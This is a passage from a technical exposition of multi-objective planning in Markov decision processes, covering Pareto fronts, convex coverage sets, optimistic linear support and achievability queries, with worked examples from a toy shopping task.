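Other reports of explosive growth concern a different quantity. *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision* (Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas, 2020) counts the returns of pure policies that no other pure policy beats. In one of its examples, the agent makes d choices, and choice i adds 2^i to one of two metrics. This gives 2^d different returns, none better than another. They all lie on one line because the two metrics always add up to the same total. If the agent can randomize, the feasible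 set is therefore a segment, and the agent needs to store only its two corners.

Mandow and colleagues also measured how the number of undominated returns grows in a game where a submarine moves right or down through a grid towards treasure on the sea floor, and drifts in the other direction 20 per cent of the time. There were 56 undominated returns with four columns, 3,542 with five and 34,243 with six. The computation for seven columns did not finish within 96 hours. These counts also overstate the number of corners, since they include returns inside the hull.

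### Pruning with a known error

When the exact sets have too many corners, a planner can delete those that barely change the shape. Suppose it prunes each V(s) so that every deleted point lies within a distance δ of the remaining set. Averaging over next states and taking the convex hull of a union do not increase existing errors, so each step backwards adds at most δ, and the error after H steps is at most Hδ. To keep the final error within half an apple in a 50-step task, the planner can set δ to 0.01 apples.

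A few dozen corners can closely approximate a nearly round feasible set that has thousands. For example, a regular polygon with 23 corners on a circle is never further from the circle than one per cent of the radius. The number of corners needed rises quickly with the number of metrics.

The points left after this kind of pruning are all feasible, so the planner will never accept a target that the agent cannot meet, though it may reject a feasible one close to the boundary.

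Rounding does not have this property. Mandow and colleagues round every component of every return to a multiple of ε. With q metrics and single-step rewards that span a range R, this leaves at most ⌈(Rn + 1)/ε⌉^(q−1) returns per state after n rounds. In the six-column game, rounding with ε = 0.01 reduced the 34,243 returns to 238. But with ε = 0.1, the rounded returns dominated an area of 253.0, against 252.6 for the exact ones, so some rounded returns were better than any pure policy can achieve. A planner that uses rounded sets has to allow for this, for example by keeping its targets away from the boundary.

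### Convex hull value iteration

If the process has loops, there is no last state from which to start. With a discount factor γ below 1, a planner can instead begin with a guess for every set and improve all of them repeatedly. Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, call this convex hull value iteration. Their algorithm stores the corners of a set Q(s,a) for every state and action, and in each round replaces them with the corners of

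r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s,a)(s′) · conv ⋃_{a′} Q(s′,a′),

where r(s,a) is the average immediate change. Apart from the discount, these are the two Bellman equations for sets combined into one.

The convergence proof looks at one direction at a time. The support function h_X(w) is the largest value of w·x over the points x of a set X. For a Minkowski sum, the support functions add up, and for the hull of a union the largest one counts. The update therefore gives

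h_{Q(s,a)}(w) ← w·r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s,a)(s′) max_{a′} h_{Q(s′,a′)}(w).

For fixed w, this is ordinary value iteration with the single reward w·r(s,a), so it converges. A closed convex set is determined by its support function, so the sets also converge, at the same rate per round.

The rounds themselves take more computation. With d > 3 metrics, Barrett and Narayanan estimate that adding two hulls with n corners each takes on the order of n^(2⌊d/2⌋) operations if the planner forms all n² sums and then takes their hull. In the worst case, all |A|^|S| pure policies are optimal for some weighting. But in their own test, where an agent on a grid had to collect two resources and avoid attacks (three metrics), only six policies were optimal for non-negative weights. They also suggest storing a reason why each point is or isn't a corner, such as a direction in which a corner is extreme. In the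 next round, the planner can check the old reasons and rebuild the hull only if one of them fails.

### What the algorithm discards

In its general form, convex hull value iteration preserves the whole feasible set, because the points it drops can be recovered by mixing the corners it keeps. In Barrett and Narayanan's example, a guinea pig can run to one of four places, which offer hay and carrot in the amounts (1,0), (0,1), (0.6,0.6) and (0.7,0.4). The last is not the best choice under any weighting, because it lies inside the triangle formed by the other three.

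A common shortcut causes this loss. If all weights are known to be non-negative, Barrett and Narayanan recommend computing only the part of the hull that such weights can select, and they estimate that this divides the work by 2^d. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) describes the algorithm with a related pruning step that removes every point that another point beats or equals on all metrics.

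If more apples and lower spending are always better in the shopping task, the shortcut keeps (0,0), (3,1) and (6,4) and drops both corners that involve the bus, (0,1) and (3,3). The remaining triangle covers 40 per cent of the pentagon. This is harmless if the user wants as many apples as possible for little money. But with an aspiration set, a metric need not have a preferred direction, and a planner using the shortcut would wrongly reject the target of four apples and three euros. The planner therefore has to compute the hull for weights of every sign.

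### Loops and fixed points

If the planner starts from the zero vector in every state, the sets after k rounds contain the expected returns of the first k steps. If no single step changes any metric by more than C, the remaining steps contribute at most γᵏC/(1 − γ) to each metric. With γ = 0.9 and C = 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 takes 66 rounds. To ensure that every set contains only feasible returns, the planner can start from the returns of some fixed policy instead. The sets after k rounds then contain the expected returns of an agent that chooses freely for k steps and follows that policy afterwards.

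Li and colleagues note that the number of time-dependent policies early dynamic programming methods had to handle grows exponentially with the horizon. Taking convex hulls can avoid much of this growth. Suppose an agent in a single state adds 1 to either of two metrics at every step, with γ = 1/2. By varying its choice over time, it can attain every point on the segment from (2,0) to (0,2) without randomizing, but the two endpoints are enough to describe the hull. Barrett and Narayanan warn that the hulls can still have more corners during the iteration than in the limit.

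Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, study the fixed points of the Bellman update, which are the sets of returns it leaves unchanged. They treat each policy's returns from all starting states as one function, and prove that the set of all these functions is the largest fixed point. The empty set is also a fixed point. So is the set of functions for policies that eventually settle on one particular action for good, because they still settle on it if a free choice is added at the beginning, but this set is generally not closed. Among non-empty, closed and bounded sets, the fixed point is unique, because each update shrinks the distance between any two of them to at most γ times its previous value.

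Feinstein and colleagues also show that a planner cannot freely combine returns from different states. In their example, the agent's actions don't affect how it moves between states A and B, but at each step it chooses which of two costs to incur, always one unit. It can incur only the first cost if it starts in A, or only the second if it starts in B. No single policy based only on the current state and time does both, because the two starts can lead to the same state at the same time. An agent that remembers where it started can do both, but for any one starting state, a policy without that memory can achieve the same average returns. The recursion for the separate feasible sets V(s) still holds.

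Without discounting, loops can give the equations more than one solution. Suppose the agent in the shopping task can also wait at home for free, as often as it likes. V(home) must then equal the hull of itself and the pentagon. Every convex set that contains the pentagon satisfies this, so the largest solution is no longer the feasible set. Iterating from the zero vector still gives the right answer here, because waiting forever yields (0,0), which the agent can also get by staying at home.

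## Pareto fronts and convex coverage sets

The backward recursion finds everything the agent can achieve, including combinations that few users would choose. A user who prefers more apples and less spending would not choose an average of three apples for three euros when the agent can average three apples for one euro. Most multi-objective researchers therefore look only for the part of the feasible set where no such improvement is possible.

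### Which returns to keep

To define the Pareto front, the user first has to fix a preferred direction for each metric. One return dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the feasible returns that no other feasible return dominates. In the shopping task, it runs from (0,0) through (3,1) to (6,4), along two of the pentagon's five sides.

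All other points of the pentagon are dominated but still feasible. For example, (4,2) dominates (4,3) because it costs one euro less, and (5,3) dominates (4,3) because it yields one more apple. An agent that does not maximize may still aim for (4,3), which gives it a wider choice of policies than a corner such as (3,1).

A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains an optimal policy for every non-negative weighting of the metrics. Suppose the user gives weight w to apples and 1 − w to saving money, so that a return of a apples and e euros spent scores w·a − (1 − w)·e. Staying at home is optimal up to w = 1/4, walking to buy a small pack between 1/4 and 1/2, and walking to buy a large pack above 1/2. These three policies form a convex coverage set. Six of the nine pure policies are optimal for some weighting, because four of them return (0,0). *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective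 Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains that a coverage set needs only one optimal policy per weighting.

The word "convex" can mislead. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* warns that "convex hull" in this literature often means only the points that are optimal for some weighting. In that sense, the "convex hull" of the shopping task is the front, not the pentagon. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) describes a convex coverage set as a "finite convex subset" of the front, although a finite set with more than one point is never convex in the geometric sense.

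Qiu and colleagues prove that if the agent can randomize, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it is optimal for some strictly positive weighting. If some weights may be zero, the optimal policies also include weakly Pareto optimal ones, which no other policy beats on every metric. In their example, two options both score 0.8 on the first metric but 0.2 and 0.7 on the second, so a planner that gives the second metric no weight may return the option that scores 0.2.

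### Optimistic linear support

Once the weights are fixed, the task has a single reward, and any standard planner can solve it. A planner that tries weights on a regular grid may miss corners of the front and solve many problems that lead to the same policy. Optimistic linear support instead picks the weights at which the current set of policies could improve the most. *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek) applies this idea to teams of agents that make a joint decision, and *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning Under Uncertainty* (Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues, 2014) adapts it to planning problems that standard methods can solve only approximately.

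In the shopping task, the planner first solves the two extreme weightings, finding (0,0) at w = 0 and (6,4) at w = 1. Their scores are 0 and 10w − 4, which are equal at w = 0.4. This is a corner weight, a point where the best known return changes. The planner solves the task there and finds (3,1), which creates two new corner weights, 0.25 and 0.5.

| Weight on apples | Best known score | Highest possible score | Return found | True best score |
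|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | none | none | (6, 4) | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2.4 | (3, 1) | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | nothing better | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 | nothing better | 0 |

The third column follows from the convexity of the true best score, which is a maximum of linear functions of w. Between two solved weights, this score can't rise above the straight line joining the two best scores. At w = 0.4, the line from 0 to 6 has a height of 2.4, so a new policy could gain at most 2.4. After the third solution, the possible gains are 0.5 at w = 0.5 and 0.375 at w = 0.25, so the planner tries w = 0.5 first. With more than two metrics, the planner can compute the bound with a small linear program that finds the highest score a hypothetical return could have without exceeding the best scores at the solved weights.

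The planner needs to check only corner weights. Between two neighbouring corner weights, a single known return is best, and its score is linear in w. The true best score minus this linear score is convex, so it is largest at one of the two corner weights. If no corner weight allows an improvement, no other weight does, so the set is complete.

A user who accepts a small error can stop the planner earlier. With a tolerance of 0.5, it stops after three solutions. The coverage set is already complete by then, but the planner has shown only that further solutions could not improve the value for any weighting by more than 0.5. Users can set this tolerance in *Linear Support*, the MORL-Baselines implementation of the algorithm, where it defaults to zero.

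With two metrics and a front with N corners, optimistic linear support solves at most 2N − 1 ordinary planning problems, provided that the solver always returns corners of the front. N of these solutions find a new corner, and the others each confirm that nothing lies beyond an edge. More metrics can require many more confirmations, since with four, the number of corner weights can grow with the square of the number of corners. Consistent with this, Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek found their version of the algorithm faster than a method that builds the whole set by eliminating agents one at a time, but only for small and medium numbers of metrics.

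The guarantee requires the solver to find an optimal solution for every weighting. If the solver is only guaranteed to come within ε of the best score, the variant in *Bounded Approximations* still produces a set that comes within ε for every weighting. The paper's second method samples weights from a prior over the user's preferences and improves the policies where they are most likely to matter. On the paper's test problems, both methods produced near-optimal sets orders of magnitude faster than existing techniques.

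Deep reinforcement learning has no such bound. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses optimistic linear support to choose weights, then trains a neural network for each weighting. It ranks the corner weights by their distance to an assumed upper bound. But if a trained policy falls short of the best possible score, the true front can lie above that bound, so a small gap does not prove that the set is nearly complete.

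### Moving from corner to corner

Li and colleagues solve a weighted problem only once, to find a first corner of the front. From there, they use the fact that neighbouring corners almost surely belong to pure policies that differ in a single state. For each corner, their algorithm

1. evaluates every pure policy that differs from the current one in one state, and discards those that another of these policies dominates;
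2. computes the convex hull of the current return and the remaining ones, and picks out the faces that meet at the current return;
3. keeps the faces that belong to the Pareto front, and adds their corners to a queue of corners to explore.

In the shopping task, suppose the first policy is to walk to the market and buy a large pack, which returns (6,4). Changing one choice gives (0,0), (3,1) or (3,3), and (3,1) dominates (3,3). The convex hull of (6,4), (0,0) and (3,1) is a triangle with two sides that meet at (6,4). Only the side to (3,1) belongs to the front, so the planner continues from (3,1).

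With two metrics, connecting neighbouring corners gives the whole front, but with three a planner also has to find out which corners span a common face. An edge can belong to the front even if neither of the facets that meet there does. Suppose more of each metric is better and two adjacent facets have outward normals (3,−1,1) and (−1,3,1). Each normal has a negative component, so from any point inside either facet the agent can move to a better return. But the normals add up to (2,2,2), so every point of the shared edge is optimal when all three metrics have equal weight. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, a face belongs to the front exactly when some non-negative combination of the normals of the facets that meet there is positive in every component.

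The algorithm returns the exact front when the process is finite, discounted and fully known, and every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The shopping task violates the last condition, so the search can fail there. If the first policy stays at home and would leave the market without buying anything, changing one choice gives only (0,0) or (0,1). Reaching (3,1) takes two changes, one at home and one at the market. Unless the planner also follows up policies whose returns are equal, it stops with (0,0) as the whole front. It can avoid this by assuming a small probability that the agent starts at the market, but this introduces a small error in every return.

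For each corner, the method evaluates S(A − 1) neighbouring policies in a process with S states and A actions. Li and colleagues argue that this takes less computation than optimistic linear support, which has to solve a new planning problem each time, but that isn't always true. With a hundred states and five actions, there are 400 neighbours, and common planning methods often find an optimal policy after far fewer than 400 evaluations. The comparison depends on how much computation a planner needs to update an evaluation when the policy changes in only one state.

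Their experiments used processes with five and eight states. With three metrics, the method found every face of the true front. As the number of actions grew, it remained practical, while a benchmark that takes the hull of all undominated pure policies became too slow. Eight states and seven actions give about 5.8 million pure policies. With four metrics, the method found the corners faster than optimistic linear support as the problems grew. This advantage may be smaller with two or three metrics, because confirming solutions can start to take up most of optimistic linear support's work at four. The tests are too small to show how either method performs on processes with thousands of states.

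Luo and Pappas derive a similar structure for long-run average costs in tasks that never end. They assume a finite unichain process, but don't require a positive starting probability in every state. If the front has more than one corner, each corner has between 1 and S(A − 1) neighbouring corners on the front. Luo and Pappas describe the front but don't give a general algorithm with measured running times.

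Finding the corners of the front is much simpler in some problems. In Luo and Pappas's example, a sensor decides at every step whether to send an update over an unreliable channel, and the designer wants low estimation error and few transmissions. Under a stability condition, every corner of the front comes from a threshold policy, which transmits once a certain time has passed since the last successful update. The designer can therefore find all corners by raising the threshold one step at a time and evaluating each policy, without solving a planning problem. The example also shows why sampling weights is wasteful. When 30 per cent of transmissions succeed, the same policy is optimal for every transmission cost between 108.7 and 178.1, so all samples in that range return the same corner.

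### When a convex coverage set is enough

Roijers (2015), in *Efficient Methods for Multi-Objective Decision-Theoretic Planning*, criticizes researchers for often treating the Pareto front as the solution without asking what users need. He argues that a convex coverage set is enough if the user's preferences are linear or the agent can randomize, and that it is typically much easier to compute. Li and colleagues object that this set contains only the corners, and Qiu and colleagues object that linear weights can miss good pure policies. Specifying the user's utility function and the policies the agent may use resolves most of this disagreement.

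If the user's utility is a weighted sum of the metrics, a convex coverage set is enough by definition, even for an agent restricted to pure policies. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) gives the natural case in which every objective is a resource traded on an open market, so prices serve as the weights. Recent applied work often assumes linear utility. For example, *From Intents to Actions* (2026), on autonomous networks, uses convex coverage sets for users whose linear preferences may change.

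*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that answers a prompt with a set of up to m responses. The training objective scores the set by its best response under a randomly drawn weighting. If m is large enough, every optimal set includes each response that is the unique best for some weighting, because leaving one out would lower the score over a range of weightings with positive probability. These responses form the smallest convex coverage set. A response that is not the best for any weighting adds nothing to the objective, even if no other response dominates it.

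With a non-linear utility, the best policy may be a mixture. A user who wants at least four apples on average for as little money as possible should get (4,2). None of the three policies in the coverage set returns this, but the agent can attain it by walking to the market and buying a small pack with probability 2/3 and a large one otherwise. Luo and Pappas prove that for any strictly increasing utility of K average metrics, some mixture of at most K Pareto optimal pure policies is optimal. In their sensor example, a penalty that rises steeply around a certain transmission rate puts the best policy in the middle of an edge. The coverage set therefore contains all the policies needed for the best mixture, but the planner still has to find that mixture. Some mixtures of corners are dominated. For example, a fair coin toss between (0,0) and (6,4) gives (3,2), which is worse than (3,1) because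 it costs more for the same number of apples.

Linear weights also give the user little control over which point on an edge the planner chooses. At w = 0.5, every return on the edge from (3,1) to (6,4) has the same score, so the planner may choose any of them. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the best value attainable on each metric separately. In the shopping task, those values are six apples and zero euros, so with equal weights the planner minimizes the larger of 6 − a and e. On the front, these are equal at (4,2), so the planner chooses that point.

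A convex coverage set can omit the best policy if the agent must use a pure policy and the utility is not linear. In the earlier example with returns (0,2), (0.9,0.9) and (2,0), a user who cares about the worse of the two metrics prefers the middle return, but no weighted sum selects it. Tchebycheff scalarization selects it because its largest shortfall from (2,2) is 1.1, compared with 2 for each of the other returns. However, the planner can then no longer use the simple Bellman equation, and Qiu and colleagues leave efficient algorithms for pure policies as an open problem.

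Neither the Pareto front nor a convex coverage set is enough for a user who judges single runs instead of averages, or for one whose aspiration set contains only dominated returns such as (4,3).

### Recovering the whole polytope

The same algorithms can find the rest of the boundary if weights may be negative. A negative weight on a metric reverses its preferred direction. For example, if the planner looks for fewer apples and more spending, the Pareto front becomes the path from (0,1) through (3,3) to (6,4). Every corner of a polytope is the unique best point for some weighting with no zero components, so a planner can find all corners by computing a convex coverage set for each of the 2^d combinations of directions. This takes four runs with two metrics and 1,024 with ten.

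A planner can also search in all directions and keep an inner and an outer approximation of the feasible set. For each direction u, a vector of weights of any sign, the planner solves the task with the single reward u·r(s,a). The best score is the value h(u) of the feasible set's support function, and the optimal policy has some expected return v with u·v = h(u). Every feasible return x must satisfy u·x ≤ h(u), so the inequalities from all solved directions define an outer bound. The convex hull of the returns v is an inner bound, because the agent can mix the policies that produced them.

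In the shopping task, the planner might start by finding the highest and lowest averages of each metric. The outer bound is then a rectangle of six apples by four euros, with an area of 24. If the solver returns (0,0) and (6,4), the inner bound is only the segment between them. The planner next solves the two directions perpendicular to this segment, (2,−3) and (−2,3), and the best score in each is 3. If the solver returns (3,1) and (3,3), the inner bound becomes a parallelogram with an area of 6, and the inequalities −3 ≤ 2a − 3e ≤ 3 reduce the area of the outer bound to 10.5. The feasible set itself, the pentagon, has an area of 7.5.

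After these six solutions, the planner can already tell whether many targets are achievable. The agent can achieve the return (4,3), which lies in the inner bound, but not (0,3), which lies outside the outer bound. The targets (0, 0.8) and (6, 3.5) lie between the bounds, so the planner needs to solve more directions to find out that the agent can achieve the first but not the second.

The natural direction to search next is perpendicular to a side of the inner bound. If the solution lies beyond that side, the planner enlarges the inner bound to include it. Otherwise, the side is part of the true boundary. The search ends when the planner has confirmed every side. If it stops earlier, once every side can move outward by at most ε, the error can exceed ε near the corners. A feasible return can be up to √2·ε from the inner bound at a right-angled corner, and further at a sharper one.

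Li and colleagues' method also extends to the whole polytope, since their theorem about neighbouring policies covers the entire boundary. To do this, the planner keeps dominated neighbours and skips the test for Pareto optimal faces. In the shopping task, it then finds the side from (6,4) to (3,3) as well as the one from (6,4) to (3,1).

In undiscounted tasks with loops, negative weights can lead a planner to maximize spending by sending the agent in circles forever. If the solver is approximate, a suboptimal policy still gives a valid point for the inner bound, provided that the planner evaluates it correctly. But the policy's score may be below h(u), so an inequality based on that score could exclude feasible targets. The outer bound is valid only if the planner uses a guaranteed upper limit on the best score.

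## Checking whether a target is achievable

A user with one fixed target doesn't need the whole feasible set or the whole front. In the shopping task, the user may only want to know whether the agent can average at least four apples for at most two euros. This is an achievability query, a check of whether one policy can meet several bounds at once. Bounds that can be met separately can't always be met together. For example, the agent can average six apples or spend nothing, but no single policy does both.

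Most algorithms for such queries come from probabilistic model checking, in which a program verifies whether a system with random behaviour meets its requirements. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) distinguishes three types of query. An achievability query returns yes or no. A numerical query returns the best value of one metric given bounds on all the others, such as the highest average number of apples for at most two euros. A Pareto query returns the whole front. The bounds can concern expected totals or the probability of reaching certain states, with or without a limit on the number of steps.

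### Adding bounds to the flow constraints

The flow constraints on visit counts already describe everything a policy can do on average, so the planner only has to add the user's bounds. In the shopping task, it looks for non-negative counts with

stay + walk + bus = 1,

small + large + leave = walk + bus/2,

3·small + 6·large ≥ 4,

bus + small + 4·large ≤ 2.

This is a linear program, so it can be solved in polynomial time. One solution is walk = 1, small = 2/3 and large = 1/3, with all other counts zero. This is the earlier mixture of (3,1) and (6,4), which averages (4,2).

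If the user allows only 1.5 euros, the program has no solution. Subtracting euros from apples gives 2·small + 2·large − bus. The agent can't buy more packs than it makes visits to the market, so the difference is at most 2(walk + bus/2) − bus = 2·walk, which is at most 2. Four apples for 1.5 euros would require a difference of 2.5.

Etessami and colleagues set up this kind of program for processes that may contain loops, where the agent wants to reach several sets of target states F₁, …, F_k with given probabilities. Let α(v) be the probability of starting in state v, and p(v,γ,v′) the probability that action γ leads from v to v′. For states v outside the target sets, the variables y(v,γ) are the visit counts. For every target state v, y(v) is the probability of reaching it. All variables are non-negative, and they satisfy

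Σ_γ y(v,γ) − Σ_{v′,γ′} p(v′,γ′,v) y(v′,γ′) = α(v) for v outside the targets,

y(v) = Σ_{v′,γ′} p(v′,γ′,v) y(v′,γ′) for target states v,

Σ_{v∈F_i} y(v) ≥ r_i for each required probability r_i.

Loops cause a difficulty because an agent that circles forever visits some states infinitely often. The planner therefore first deletes every state from which the agent can't reach any target. Etessami and colleagues show that the planner can then ignore policies that get stuck, and that the remaining memoryless policies have finite visit counts. They assume that the agent never leaves a target state.

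Their main theorem is that the program has a solution exactly when some policy meets the bounds, and that a memoryless policy is then enough, as in acyclic processes. To show that memory gives no advantage, they suppose that a policy with memory achieves a vector r that no memoryless policy can. Since the memoryless policies achieve a convex set, some non-negative weights would give r a higher score than every point in that set. This is impossible because a weighted score is a single reward, and some memoryless policy is always optimal for a single reward.

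The program can also handle strict bounds. To check whether the agent can average more than four apples for two euros, the planner requires at least 4 + z apples and maximizes z. The maximum is zero, so the agent cannot average more than four.

### Requirements about whole runs

Some requirements concern the order or repetition of events. For a server with two clients, Etessami and colleagues consider the property "every request from client i eventually receives a response", and the designer may want each client's property to hold with a certain probability. Temporal logic is a formal language for such statements. The reduction to reachability has four steps:

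1. Translate each property into an automaton, a small machine that reads the run as it unfolds, and add the automata's states to the states of the process.
2. For each subset R of the properties, find the states from which the agent can satisfy every property in R with probability 1.
3. From each of these states, add an action that leads to a new final state s_R.
4. Replace the probability of property i by the probability of reaching any s_R whose subset R contains i.

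Solving the linear program then settles the query. In the original process, the agent follows the policy given by the solution until it would move to some s_R, then switches to a policy that guarantees the properties in R.

Such a policy can need both memory and randomness. Suppose an agent can keep returning to room 1 or leave it for good and settle in room 2, and the user wants each room to have a positive probability of being visited infinitely often. The agent can toss a coin on its first visit to room 1 and stick to the result. If it instead tosses a new coin on every visit, it eventually leaves with probability 1, so the probability of visiting room 1 infinitely often is 0.

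Etessami and colleagues' algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the process but doubly exponential in the length of the temporal-logic formulas. The worst case is doubly exponential even for a single formula. If the user only requires that some properties hold with probability 1 and others with probability above zero, a search of the graph of possible transitions is enough, without a linear program.

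The same approach can approximate the Pareto curve. An ε-approximate curve is a set of achievable vectors such that every achievable r satisfies r ≤ (1 + ε)t for some t in the set. For a fixed number of properties, Etessami and colleagues can compute one in time polynomial in the size of the process and in 1/ε, even when the exact curve has too many corners to list in polynomial time. For example, suppose there are two probabilities, each between 0.01 and 1, and ε = 0.01. We can divide the range of the first into 463 intervals whose ends differ by a factor of at most 1.01, and keep only the achievable point with the highest second probability in each interval. The approximate curve may not show whether a target within one per cent of the exact curve is achievable, so such a target needs its own achievability query.

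### Searching for a separating weight

Linear programs for large models can run out of memory. Etessami and colleagues noted that their approximation only needs a routine that optimizes weighted sums of the objectives, which could use value iteration. Forejt and colleagues built their algorithm around this idea. They reverse the sign of every metric with an upper limit, so that more is always better. Four apples for two euros becomes the target t = (4, −2). The planner then repeats these steps:

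1. Choose non-negative weights w under which t scores higher than every return found so far.
2. Solve the planning problem with the single reward given by these weights, and compute the return q of the optimal policy.
3. If w·q < w·t, reject the target.
4. Otherwise, add q to the list. If some mixture of the listed returns meets all bounds, accept.

A rejection is correct because any return that meets the bounds would score at least w·t, while the best achievable score is only w·q. An acceptance is correct because the agent can carry out the mixture by drawing one of the policies before it starts.

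Forejt and colleagues recommend starting with each metric alone and then choosing the weights that put t as far as possible beyond the known returns, which takes a small linear program. In the shopping task, this gives the same weights for both budgets:

| Weights on apples and on saving | Return found (apples, euros) | Best score | Score of 4 apples for 2 euros | Score of 4 apples for 1.5 euros |
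|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | (6, 4) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 and 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | (3, 1) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

After two solutions, the planner can't tell whether the agent can average four apples for 2 euros or for 1.5 euros, because the mixture of (6,4) and (0,0) that yields four apples costs 2.67 euros. The third solution, (3,1), settles both queries. Mixing it with (6,4) gives an average of four apples for 2 euros, so the first target is achievable. The second is not, because four apples for 1.5 euros would score 0.7 and no policy scores more than 0.6.

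The weights 0.4 and 0.6 are therefore a certificate that the second target is infeasible. Equal weights are another, and they lead to the earlier argument about apples minus euros. To check a certificate without solving the planning problem again, a user needs an upper bound U(s) on the remaining score in each state. For apples minus euros, we can try U = 2 at home and at the market. At the market, the three actions score 0, 2 and 2. At home, staying scores 0, walking at most 2, and the bus at most −1 + ½·2 = 0. No action exceeds the bound, so no policy can score more than 2. A claim that a target is feasible is also easy to check, by evaluating the policies in the mixture. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies evidence of this kind for temporal-logic properties.

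Each round either rejects the target or finds a point on a new face of the feasible set, so the search always ends. In the worst case, the number of faces grows exponentially with the size of the model, so the method, unlike linear programming, is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

For a numerical query, the planner raises the target until no higher one is achievable. Suppose the query is for the most apples obtainable for two euros, and the planner has already found the points (0,0) and (6,4), where the first number is apples and the second is euros. Mixing these equally gives the first target, three apples for two euros. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 then lead to (3,1), which can be mixed with (6,4) to raise the target to four apples. With equal weights, no achievable point scores higher than the target's score of 1, so four is the maximum.

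The planner can also combine metrics that have a step limit with metrics that don't. It first runs value iteration for the metrics without a limit and evaluates each of them under the policy it finds. It then works backwards from the latest deadline, adding each limited metric when it reaches that metric's deadline. The final policy can choose differently at each step before the latest deadline, but the planner doesn't need to store a separate copy of the model for each step.

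### Benchmark results

Forejt and colleagues compared their method with an earlier implementation based on linear programming, on a 2.66 GHz computer with 8 GB of memory. These are some of the times in seconds:

| Model | States | Objectives | Numerical query, linear program | Numerical query, value iteration | Whole front, value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 61,017 | 2 | 144.06 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
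| Consensus protocol, larger | 181,129 | 2 | out of memory | 2.83 | 3.44 |
| Task scheduler | 31,965 | 2 | 59.15 | 6.10 | 8.08 |
| Task scheduler, larger | 2,457,510 | 2 | out of memory | 3,938.94 | 5,361.86 |
| Team formation | 907,993 | 3 | out of memory | 9.49 | 141.76 |

Achievability queries took about as long as numerical ones. When both methods finished, value iteration was between 3 and about 165 times faster. Numerical queries required solving at most eight weighted problems, far fewer than in the worst case.

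With two objectives, computing the whole front often took only slightly longer than a single query. With three, computing the team formation front required solving 57 weighted problems, while the single query required two. Asking only about the target therefore saves the most computation when there are several objectives. The comparison is from 2012, and linear programming software has improved since then, so the speed-ups may be smaller today.

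### From one-sided bounds to any convex set

An aspiration set can also exclude values that are too high. If the set is a polytope, each facet gives an inequality u·x ≤ b on the average return x, and the planner can add these inequalities to the linear program. If the user lists the corners c₁, …, c_m instead, the planner requires x = Σ λⱼcⱼ, with non-negative λⱼ that add up to 1. Either way, the planner does not need to compute the corners or facets of the feasible set.

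The planner can also treat u·x as a new metric, which turns any polytope into a list of one-sided bounds. An interval becomes two bounds on the same metric. For totals without a step limit, Forejt and colleagues require non-negative rewards and bounds that all point in the same direction, so their algorithm doesn't cover a two-sided interval in a process with loops. The restriction doesn't affect the shopping task, which ends after at most two steps.

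More generally, two closed and bounded convex sets have no point in common exactly when some direction u separates them, meaning every point of one scores lower than every point of the other. The weights in u may now have any sign. Suppose a user wants the agent to spend between two and three euros on average and bring home at most one apple. With a weight of 3 on euros and −2 on apples, every return in the aspiration set scores at least 3·2 − 2·1 = 4. But no feasible return scores more than 3, so the target is infeasible.

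To find such a direction, the planner can take the closest pair of points between the aspiration set E and the hull of the returns found so far, and let u point from the hull's point to E's point. It then solves the planning problem with weights u. If the best score is below the lowest score in E, it rejects the target. Otherwise, the new return lies outside the hull, so the planner adds it to the hull and repeats the process until the hull meets E. If the solver always returns pure policies, this takes finitely many rounds, because a finite acyclic process has finitely many pure policies. Miryoosefi and colleagues also use a sequence of single-reward problems to steer a learning agent towards a convex set.

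When a target is infeasible, the user may want to know what the agent can achieve instead. If the target is four apples for 1.5 euros, the nearest feasible return is 3.75 apples for 1.75 euros. Which return is nearest depends on the units, and here a difference of one apple counts as much as a difference of one euro. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) cites a method by Robinson and Su that finds the nearest achievable point when several agents share out tasks. The paper's own contribution is constrained convex optimization of total rewards. Since the distance to a convex set is a convex function, this kind of optimization could in principle also handle aspiration sets with curved boundaries.

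### What becomes hard without randomness

When metrics add up over steps, as in the shopping task, the linear program has one variable for each state-action pair and one extra constraint for each bound. Checking whether a target is achievable therefore takes polynomial time, even with many metrics.

Reaching many separate target sets can be harder, because the agent may pass through one on the way to another and has to remember which ones it has visited. Tracking this for n sets can multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the number of objectives is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

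Delgrange and colleagues study policies that must be pure and memoryless. Pure policies are useful because random choices make runs impossible to reproduce, so the system is harder to debug, and because a manufacturer normally wants every copy of a product to have the same design. In the shopping task, no pure policy achieves four apples for two euros. Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether some pure memoryless policy meets the bounds is NP-complete, even with two objectives, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

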